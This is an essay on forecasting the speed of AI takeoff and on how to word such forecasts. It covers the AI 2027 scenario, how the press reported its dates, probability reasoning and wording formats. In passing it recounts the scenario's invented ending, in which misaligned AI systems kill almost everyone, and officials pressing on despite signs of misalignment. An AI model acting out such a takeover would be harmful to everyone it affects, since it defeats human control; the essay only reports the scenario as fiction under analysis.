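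Critics of AI risk sometimes make the related complaint that speculative warnings distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present effects or its benefits. People worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, even after reading the catastrophe headlines.

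People surveyed at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 moved the other way, towards the speaker's warning. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of that risk among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their confidence in their answers also rose, most among those who had known little about the subject. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

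Hearing objections evidently didn't make this audience dismiss the warning. But the audience was self-selected, there was no comparison group, and the speaker himself asked the questions, so the result is weak evidence about the public. None of these studies varied how much uncertainty an AI forecast admitted, so the sea-level and sports experiments remain the best guide to how people respond to that.

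### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander used the name "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because nobody can predict how a situation will turn out, it will turn out fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had stressed how unpredictable the effects of AI were. Alexander gave the counterexample of an alien starship heading for Earth, which nobody would assume was safe just because they couldn't predict what it would do.

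If nobody can tell how takeoff will go, nobody can conclude that it will go well, because that is itself a prediction. Nobody can conclude that it will be a disaster either, for the same reason.

The same mistake is harder to see when the conclusion is a decision. Suppose $1 billion of preparations would prevent $20 billion of damage if takeoff lasted less than a year, and would otherwise be useless. A government that wants to minimize expected cost should spend the money if the chance of such a takeoff is above 5%. An official who refuses because "nobody knows" is acting as though the chance were below 5%, and she would need to know something about takeoff to justify that.

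A reader who dismisses an uncertain forecast may have a reason to think the predicted event is unlikely, for example that most predictions of technological upheaval have come true late or not at all. Her reasoning is fallacious if she treats the event as unlikely without defending that estimate.

Alexander added that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. This works less well for takeoff. The official's ignorance is still a reason not to offer confident reassurance, but the probability she should give instead depends on how she lists the possibilities. If she divides them into "under a year" and "a year or longer" and treats each as equally likely, a fast takeoff gets 50%, but if she divides them into months, years, decades and never, it gets 25%.

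### When wider uncertainty raises expected damage

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and his colleagues went further in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014), arguing that greater uncertainty about warming is usually a reason for more concern because it raises the expected damage.

Suppose warming averages 3 °C across the possible outcomes, and damage equals the square of the warming. Every row of the next table except the first has two equally likely outcomes.

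| Possible warming | Average warming | Average damage if damage is warming squared | Average damage if damage is three times warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C for certain | 3 °C | 9 | 9 |
| 2 °C or 4 °C | 3 °C | 10 | 9 |
| 1 °C or 5 °C | 3 °C | 13 | 9 |

In the third column, the good outcome reduces damage by less than the bad outcome increases it. Warming of 1 °C instead of 3 °C reduces damage by 8 units, while warming of 5 °C increases it by 16. In general, if the two outcomes lie a distance s on either side of an average m, the expected damage is m² + s², so it grows as the outcomes move apart.

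The argument holds only if each extra degree does more harm than the one before. If every degree does the same harm, as in the last column, uncertainty doesn't change the expected damage. If each extra degree does less harm than the one before, wider uncertainty lowers the expected damage.

The average must also stay the same. Someone who moves from "3 °C for certain" to "3 °C or nothing, with equal chances" has become more uncertain, but her expected damage has fallen from 9 to 4.5. Skeptics do something similar when they widen a takeoff forecast by adding the possibility that no takeoff happens.

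Climate damage plausibly meets the first condition over much of its range. For takeoff, uncertainty can raise or lower expected damage, depending on whether the central estimate gives governments enough time to react. Suppose they need two years, and that a shorter takeoff causes 100 units of damage while a longer one causes none. If the central estimate is three years, certainty means no damage, but an even chance of one year or five means an expected damage of 50. If the central estimate is 18 months, certainty means a damage of 100, and an even chance of six months or 30 months reduces the expected damage to 50.

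Lewandowsky's argument therefore works best against people who dismiss a forecast because its central estimate is reassuring. An official who thinks takeoff will probably take ten years can't treat the uncertainty around that figure as harmless, because most of the potential damage comes from a shorter takeoff. How much she should spend on preparing still depends on how likely a shorter takeoff is.

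### The objection that the probabilities are groundless

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no one can estimate that likelihood reliably enough to guide policy. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about human extinction, but much of it applies to takeoff. They consider three ways to justify a probability estimate.

- **Past cases.** An insurer can count car accidents. Nobody has a set of comparable events from which to count AI catastrophes.
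- **Theory.** Astronomers can work out the chance of an asteroid impact from the physics of orbits. AI has no theory of that kind.
- **Judgment.** Forecasters can give their own estimates, but for a unique event nobody can check whether they are any good at it.

A forecaster's record on ordinary questions doesn't solve the last problem, because errors about small risks barely affect forecasting scores. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster always says 1%. She is wrong by a factor of ten, but this adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier score, less than a tenth of what rounding 37% to 40% would add. Estimates of small risks also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

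Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, as a matter of legitimacy, a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number drawn from a few experts' intuitions doesn't qualify.

None of this shows that the risk is small. If the evidence can't support an estimate of 10% for the chance of catastrophe, it can't support an estimate of one in a million either. Anyone who cites Narayanan and Kapoor to show that the danger is negligible is applying their argument only to high estimates. One critic from the forecasting world accuses the two of doing the same when they use words such as "negligible", which imply a low probability.

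The most important reply is that governments can't avoid relying on some probability. If they do nothing, they are betting that preparation isn't worth its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk. In the example above, the $1 billion would be well spent whether the chance of a short takeoff were 6% or 60%, so nobody would need to settle on a figure. But someone still has to decide how far the range extends. The money would not be well spent if the chance were 0.1%, so the policy passes only if the range excludes that estimate, and excluding it is a judgment about probability.

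A campaigner for a pause in AI development similarly argues that a plan that changes with every new timeline forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. Others reply that many plans depend on timing, which determines, for instance, which US administration will make the main decisions.

Defenders of forecasting also point to events without close precedents. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. The invasion began on February 24, after several news outlets had said it wouldn't happen. The example shows that a changing number can be a useful warning. It is a weaker defence of takeoff forecasts, because there have been many invasions in the past and the forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border.

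Takeoff forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, but harder to check than forecasts of an invasion. Forecasters can test some of their models' predictions along the way, such as the acceleration factor that the AI Futures Project got wrong in August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore weaker for the next year of AI progress than for what happens after AI has taken over the research. It is still a strong objection to any costly and irreversible policy supported only by one forecaster's 12%, but a poor reason to ignore cheap preparations or to stop publishing forecasts that show how much their numbers depend on judgment.

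### Skepticism without dismissal

The philosopher Dan Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible skeptics and broadly shares their view. According to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), published in late November, these skeptics doubt that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this automation will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

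Williams thinks that doubting these claims responsibly requires accepting what AI can already do. That rules out calling current systems fancy autocomplete, confidently predicting that progress is about to stop, or assuming that human abilities depend on something machines could never reproduce.

One general reason for his doubt is that "crazy things rarely happen", so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. But he acknowledges that people who apply this rule to AI have often done badly. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. By contrast, he thinks a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the next five years of AI has held up surprisingly well.

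These successes and failures mostly concern what AI can do, so they are weaker evidence about how fast it would improve once it did AI research itself. Williams's title has the same limit, since he argues that even the best objections dispute only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. Someone who has to prepare for a takeoff mostly needs to know how fast it will be, and being right about the direction doesn't settle that.

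Williams knows of no decisive argument for the skeptics' side, so he concludes that skeptics have to allow that their opponents may be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Erdil already reasons this way, because he thinks even his lower odds of superintelligence call for a serious plan.

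## What does a vivid or confident forecast gain in attention and lose in accuracy?

Readers generally accept a range once they are reading a forecast, but few start reading because of it. The takeoff forecast that has probably reached the most people, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that follows an invented company, OpenBrain, over the next few years. The company's AI systems take over coding in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one ending, they kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control of them.

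### Why the authors wrote one story

Kokotajlo and his co-authors found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They tried to be concrete "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures", so that people could judge years later who had been right. They also offered $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

Lifland gave another reason in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Filan's (2026) interview with him on the podcast AXRP. The group wanted a wide audience and thought a story would feel more pressing and be easier to finish than an abstract argument. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and the group credits him with "the fun parts of the text" in AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The authors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look too confident.

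Lifland knew that a vaguer story is more likely to come true. He and his coauthors still forced themselves to choose specific goals for the misaligned AI, and he recalls giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a likely story. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. A story that follows the most likely course each month would contain nothing wild, but the chance of at least one wild event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. He thinks the authors probably included too few surprises, though each additional one would have given critics something improbable to attack.

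The group also runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario, in which participants act out the race to AGI. It starts at the scenario's April 2027, which the group calls the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". By then OpenBrain has only just built a superhuman coder, so nearly all of the takeoff is still to come. The group therefore had least confidence in the part of the scenario that shows how fast takeoff would be.

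### What the story gained

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched one podcast interview about the scenario, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, though he added that nobody has a crystal ball. Lifland had put the chance of a reaction this large at only about 10%.

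The story's vividness doesn't explain all the attention it received. Kokotajlo's public break with OpenAI had already made news, and Alexander's fame as a blogger also drew attention to the project. Nobody published the same forecast as a plain table, so we can't compare the two to see how much the vividness added.

Lifland thinks many readers rightly moved towards believing that AI could advance quickly, and that people who enter AI safety through the scenario have a clearer picture of the danger. But he was disappointed that so few wrote good alternatives or built on the work. Some readers objected to the scenario's form. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus, whom the group thanks for reviewing the text, called the scenario a "work of fiction", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

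### The most likely year and the median

The title led many readers to think the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027, which was only their most likely single year, or mode. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. These invented figures show how a mode and a median can differ.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
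|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | – |

No year is more likely than 2027 for the arrival of AGI, but the median is 2029, and there is an 82% chance that AGI does not arrive in 2027.

The median is later because many things could cause a delay. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. Each probably won't happen, so none appears in a story made of likely events. If they are independent, though, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

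Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander acknowledged this in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, which he subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move so fast. They had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that quickly.

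The scenario's website gave the later medians only in a footnote, which one critic called very small and easy to miss. The team chose the title by survey, after colleagues persuaded Kokotajlo that it should be short and include the year.

Taylor Gordon Lunt wrote *My AI predictions for 2027* to put his disagreement with the *AI 2027* scenario on record, and looked forward to gloating at Christmas 2027. One of the scenario's authors replied that the whole team also expected timelines longer than 2027. Lunt had mistaken the date in the scenario's title for the team's forecast, though he did disagree with them about other things, such as whether language models would soon stop improving.

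On November 22, 2025, nearly eight months after publication, the authors added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. Lifland told Filan that the name had led people to focus on dates more than the team had anticipated.

### Press reports of a "delay"

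At the end of December 2025 the group published its new AI Futures Model, which gave later dates. Newspapers reported in January that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast of doom. The Irish Examiner, reprinting a Guardian article, contrasted the old date for automated coding, 2027, with the new one, the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. A reader who remembered the scenario would naturally conclude that its lead author had moved superintelligence back by about seven years.

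In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland explains that several articles compared two different kinds of date. The old date was a most likely year, while the new one came from running the model with every parameter at its median. The articles also attributed the new date to Kokotajlo, although the parameters were Lifland's. Comparing each man's median for AGI with his own earlier median gives much smaller changes.

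| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

The journalists weren't wholly to blame, since Lifland acknowledges that the group hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The Irish Examiner also told readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. Like The Independent, it quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication and "now they are a bit longer still". But that quotation came well below a headline about a delay, which implied that there had been a fixed date.

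The episode shows one drawback of a memorable date. The authors had to spend months explaining what they had meant, and an ordinary revision looked like a retreat. Supporters had worried about this beforehand. One suggested renaming the scenario "If AI was 2027", but Kokotajlo thought the change would have large drawbacks and only repeat what the team had said from the start.

### "After All"

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. They changed their minds after METR's assessment of Anthropic, and on November 10 they published an update whose title ended "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they were more careful. They called SAR, the milestone they had mainly forecast, "likely" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and warned of possible modelling errors. The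 title replaced "likely" with "Will Happen", left out the condition and the warning, and named the intelligence explosion instead of SAR.

"Looks Like" is a hedge, but few people would translate such a conversational phrase into a probability. "After All" is more misleading, because it implies that the group predicted 2027, dropped the prediction and then turned out to be right. In April 2025, none of the authors thought an explosion by the end of 2027 was more likely than not. The headline revived the misunderstanding that the group had tried to correct in January.

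In one respect, though, the new headline was closer to its authors' views than the title *AI 2027* had been. By November they all thought SAR was more likely than not to arrive in 2027, so the most likely year and the median no longer differed for that milestone.

Nine days later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the military news site Defense One, had a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A headline can exaggerate the predicted event as easily as its probability. Here, "may" is weaker than Lifland and colleagues' "will", but superintelligence is a much larger claim than SAR.

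### Why detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more probable. "Superintelligence arrives by 2028 and China steals an American company's AI in 2027" can't be more likely than "superintelligence arrives by 2028", because every future in which both happen is also one in which superintelligence arrives by 2028. A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of being entirely right.

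People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller".

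Critics object that some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Another of the experiments avoids this problem because each person saw only one version. The participants were 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

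The invasion made the story more plausible by supplying a cause. Analysts who were asked only about a break in relations had to think of a cause themselves, and many may not have thought of a good one. *AI 2027* supplies causes throughout. Chinese spies steal a model, the theft intensifies the race, and the race gives officials a reason to keep going when they find signs of misalignment. After reading the story, a reader may think superintelligence by 2028 is more likely than if she had read only the date.

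Her new estimate isn't necessarily worse. If she had dismissed a fast takeoff because she couldn't imagine how it would happen, learning of a plausible route is a good reason to raise her estimate. Kokotajlo and his co-authors report that writing out a whole scenario made them notice connections they had missed, and sometimes made a possibility seem less likely. But it is a mistake to give the whole story a higher probability than its ending.

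### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances more highly, although the exercise had given them no new information about the election.

The effect depends on how easy the event is to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined the familiar ones thought themselves more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the vague ones thought themselves less likely to.

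Most people find superintelligence hard to imagine, more like an inflamed liver than a headache. Asking them to imagine it without help could therefore make it seem less likely, while a story about hackers, committees and leaked memos makes it easier to picture. These experiments used short descriptions and measured opinions soon afterwards, so they don't show how long the effect of an hour's reading would last.

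Detail can also put readers off. Lunt was immediately skeptical of a forecast that needed 193 pages of supporting material, and didn't read them all. He thought such a long chain of reasoning would accumulate so much uncertainty that it became worthless.

### Confident language and engagement

The best-known evidence that confidence attracts followers online comes from sports. In 2013, economics graduate students Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten analysed tweets predicting the results of baseball and American football games. They estimated that a professional pundit who called every game correctly would gain about 3% more followers, while one who sounded highly confident would gain about 17%. But pundits choose how confident to sound, so the confident ones may differ in other ways that attract followers.

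Todd Pezzuti and colleagues (2021) found in *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media* that companies' posts also drew more likes, comments and shares when they included words such as "always" and "everything". Their experiments suggested that such words make a brand seem more powerful. The finding may not apply to forecasts, since readers may want different things from a forecaster than from a brand.

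In a long study of political experts published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that those most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. Journalists may seek out bold experts, or fame may make experts bold. Either way, the forecasts the public hears are more confident than the average expert's.

However, some evidence suggests that a writer can hold attention without pretending to know the outcome. Jonah Berger and colleagues (2023), in *What Holds Attention?*, analysed 600,000 reading sessions and found that people read further when the language expressed emotions involving uncertainty, such as anxiety or hope. Readers may continue because they don't know how a story ends. The result is about suspense, so it doesn't show that people would be as engaged by a forecast's confidence intervals.

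Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) found that negative language also attracts clicks. In about 105,000 headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on random groups of visitors, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the other studies provide, but the gain per word is small.

### Measuring the loss

A more engaging forecast might reach more people but leave each of them with a less accurate belief. We can compare these effects with an invented example in which a forecaster spreads her probability fairly evenly over four lengths of takeoff, and an editor turns her forecast into a headline about a takeoff lasting months. A dismissive reader initially thinks takeoff will probably last more than a decade.

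One measure of how far a reader's beliefs are from the forecaster's is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the forecaster's probability for an outcome, q is the reader's, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two agree, and it is large if the reader gives very little probability to something the forecaster takes seriously. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, it equals the extra penalty that the reader should expect under a logarithmic scoring rule, just as (p − q)² did under the Brier score.

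| Length of takeoff | Forecaster | Headline | Dismissive reader | Headline's term in the sum | Reader's term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 20% | 70% | 2% | −0.25 | 0.46 |
| 1–3 years | 30% | 10% | 8% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3–10 years | 30% | 10% | 20% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Over 10 years | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | −0.25 |
| Total | | | | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The dismissive reader starts 0.73 nats from the forecast. Believing the headline would leave her 0.55 nats away, so although the headline is badly wrong, it would bring her 0.18 nats closer. An accurate message that she fully absorbed would bring her the whole 0.73 nats. The headline would therefore have to convince about four times as many such readers to achieve the same total improvement.

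None of the engagement studies found that confident wording comes close to quadrupling an audience, and with a 17% gain in followers the headline would still fall far short. A story like *AI 2027* may well reach more than four times as many people as a technical report, but it can leave out the headline's 70%.

The comparison changes if readers absorb only part of what they read. For example, the dismissive reader might end up halfway between her old probabilities and those in the message.

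| What she reads | How much she absorbs | Final distance from the forecast | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast | All | 0 | 0.73 |
| Accurate forecast | Half | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Headline | All | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Headline | Half | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The reader is better off half believing the headline than fully believing it, because her skepticism offsets the exaggeration. If readers absorb half of either message, the headline needs only 1.4 times as many readers as the other message. This is the example's strongest argument for exaggeration, but it depends on readers discounting both messages equally. If they discount the bolder one more, or ignore it, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

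Suppose a reader who wasn't dismissive starts with probabilities of 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%. She is only 0.07 nats from the forecast, and believing the headline would move her 0.48 nats further away. If every reader is either like her or dismissive, the headline improves beliefs on average only if at least 73% of the audience is dismissive.

The divergence doesn't measure how beliefs affect decisions. The preparations in the previous section were worth buying if the chance of a takeoff in under a year was above 5%. A reader would buy them whether she believed the headline's 70% or the accurate forecast's 20%, but the dismissive reader, who believes 2%, would refuse. If a drastic measure made sense only above 50%, however, the headline would persuade the dismissive reader to support it even though the accurate forecast doesn't justify it. Without the headline, she would have correctly rejected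 it.

The calculation also omits trust. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that takeoff will last more than a year. If it does, people who believed the headline will have reason to discount her next warning, and perhaps other forecasters' warnings too. The divergence also measures accuracy against her own probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, an equally well-informed forecaster could hold different probabilities and reach a different conclusion about whether the headline helps.

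### The case for and against

Defenders of bold forecasts argue that the public ignores words such as "probably" anyway. In an online debate about whether to tell people that AGI is near, one participant argued that most people will take away only "near" or "not near", and that "near" is the safer mistake as long as there is a real chance that it is true. Others think it is prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could arrive sooner than they expect, even when its probability is below 50%. Another argument is that people who believe in short timelines should say so publicly so that others can correct them if they are wrong.

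One defender of the title *AI 2027* doubted that the year would matter much. He argued that if AI has plainly stopped looking like an ordinary technology by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against its authors, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. Another defender thought no other title would have attracted as much attention.

Critics reply that the people who most need convincing can tell "there is a substantial chance" from "it will happen", and will think a forecaster who seems to know the date is a fraud. The critics accept that many others will treat a probability as a certainty, but see no reason for the forecaster to do it for them. One prominent critic thought the title gave up credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain, and that this would hurt others who warn about AI. Another feared that if 2027 passed without the predicted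 events, people would decide that the technology industry is always wrong and miss the warning.

The defenders' arguments justify an early, vivid warning better than they justify certainty about the year. The rounding argument is also weaker than it seems, because readers don't always round up. Many participants in the experiments on likelihood phrases took "likely" and "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50%. A forecaster can also give readers a number instead of a phrase.

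Looking back at his three favourite titles, Kokotajlo thought that only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than *AI 2027*. It would have removed the date from the title without changing the story. A critic objected that the scenario contains only a few paragraphs about superintelligence and is mostly about when powerful AI will arrive.

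## How should a takeoff forecast be worded?

A forecaster who leaves the year out of her title still has to tell readers what she expects. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years, and many of them spread their own predictions over a wide range. Ord is writing about when AI will transform the world, but his argument applies at least as well to the speed of takeoff, which forecasters understand less.

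Ord uses Kokotajlo as an example because Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for TED-AI but saw only a 27% chance of it by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", and that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". These are his impressions, but the reaction to *AI 2027* fits them.

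Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. These figures show officials that it would be a mistake to plan only for the most likely term.

One reader liked the essay but doubted that distributions would work on friends. The reader had told people that nobody really knows but that it could well happen between 2030 and 2040, and they seemed to find this uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't exclude a date before 2030 and think AI will probably get there by 2040. Someone else proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. The first reader replied that three numbers would confuse most people even more than two.

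Ord's sentence is better than the plain range because it gives readers a reason to prepare and then an idea of what to expect. But "can't exclude" could mean 1% or 30%, and people in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments rated advice worse when it used "probably". Ord's figures would make a clearer sentence of about the same length: "There's about a 20% chance by 2031 and an even chance by 2038." Nobody seems to have tested either version.

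### Defining the event

A takeoff forecast should specify when takeoff starts, when it ends and what counts as fast. Nobody could check the forecast "Takeoff will probably be fast", because it leaves out all three.

A forecaster could measure takeoff from the first SAR to superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project defines them. One who cares more about batteries and robots could use Cotra's endpoint instead, which is based on the pace of physical technology. Either endpoint is fine if the forecaster names it. Naming it matters because changing the definition can change the forecast, as in the survey where it moved the median date for AGI by decades.

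A critic of Ord's essay wanted measurable milestones and predicted years of argument over whether AI "could take over from humanity". Ord replied that precise milestones can depend on things that have little to do with what he wants to know. For example, a forecast of when AI can do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last 1%, and people may reserve some of those jobs for humans for legal or personal reasons.

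A forecaster could also name in advance who will judge whether the event has happened, such as an outside evaluator with access to the AI company. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some kinds of automation would be slow and messy to judge, especially if companies keep their most powerful systems private. SAR has this problem, since only insiders would know which researchers a company would rather keep. No experiment supports naming a judge, but without one people could argue about the forecast indefinitely.

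The next step is to state the forecast's conditions. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is sensible because their readers might cause one, and an official deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen otherwise. Officials can't simply choose to avoid a war or a market crash, so the probabilities should include their effects. A forecast that excluded every possible delay would describe a world that probably won't exist.

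Conditions also make a forecast harder to score. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues urged companies to pause or slow down. If companies did so, nobody would find out whether the forecast had been right. The forecaster can reduce this problem by also giving the probability that the condition holds, though that probability also rests on judgment.

The forecast now reads "If nobody deliberately slows AI development, the time from the first SAR to superintelligence will probably be short," but it still needs numbers.

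### Two models that disagree

Suppose the forecaster has two models of takeoff, both invented for this example. In model A, better software alone keeps progress accelerating. In model B, researchers run short of computing power for experiments. The 17th to 83rd percentile range for takeoff length is 0.3 to 2 years in model A and 1 to 8 years in model B. The other figures below assume that the logarithm of takeoff length follows a bell curve in each model.

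| Percentile | Model A | Model B | Average, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 0.3 years | 1 year | 0.45 years |
| 50th | 0.8 years | 2.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 83rd | 2 years | 8 years | 4.9 years |

A p-box is the band that encloses both distributions. Its lower edge is model A and its upper edge is model B. The shared range runs from 0.3 to 8 years. Under either model, the chance that takeoff falls inside this range is just over 80%, so someone who trusts either model can accept the range.

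The average hides the disagreement between the models, even though its single median and narrower range make it look more useful. Model A gives a 60% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and model B gives 17%, so the average is 39%. It would also be 39% if both models had given that figure, so a reader who saw only the average couldn't tell whether the modellers agreed.

The difference matters because researchers might resolve the disagreement. If they showed that model B was wrong, the chance of a takeoff under a year would rise from 39% to 60%. The average therefore has low resilience, which the p-box shows directly.

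ronbodkin's model provides a real example. Changing how quickly AI learns one kind of research taste moved TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. An average would fall around April 2028, a date that neither assumption supports. Printing both dates, each with its assumption, tells readers what the argument is about.

### When a range is too wide

Readers may object that a forecast of "0.3 to 8 years" is useless. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may respond better to guidance given as a narrow range than as a wide one. But a forecaster can't narrow the range to please them without claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

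Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. In the earlier example, a $1 billion preparation was worth buying if the chance of a takeoff under a year was above 5%. Model A gives 60% and model B gives 17%, so the preparation is worth buying under either model, despite the wide range. But suppose an expensive measure makes sense only if takeoff is more likely than not to last under two years. Model A gives an 83% chance of that and model B gives 38%. Because these estimates fall on either side of 50%, the official must either decide how much to trust each model or look for a plan that works under both.

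Some ranges are too wide for almost anyone to plan with. Another reader of Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The distribution behind it may still be useful, because it gives the chance of superintelligence by any date. When an interval is this wide, the forecaster should ask which dates or lengths matter to her readers and give the probability of each, as Ord did with presidential terms.

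### Putting in the numbers

If the forecaster trusts the two models equally, she puts the chance that takeoff would last less than two years at 60%. She could write, "Takeoff would likely take less than two years (about a 60% chance)."

This combined format has the best experimental support of any step. Readers need the number because institutions define the words so differently. Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the official scales of American and British intelligence in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* and found that they differed on every phrase. "Very likely" meant 80–95% on one and 75–85% on the other. A 60% chance is "likely" on a scale the researchers built from American survey answers, where the word covers 40–75%, but not on the IPCC's scale, where "likely" starts at 66%.

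A forecast that doesn't state a probability can be unclear. When Anthropic predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research had to ask what probability the company meant, because "we expect" suggests more than 50% but not all of Anthropic's statements gave that impression.

The forecaster should then give both tails. The average of her models gives a 19% chance of a takeoff under six months and a 17% chance of one over five years. In the sea-level experiment by Howe and her colleagues, giving both a best and a worst case raised trust in the scientists. "A 19% chance" is also less likely to be misread than "unlikely", which many people took to mean an outcome outside the models' range.

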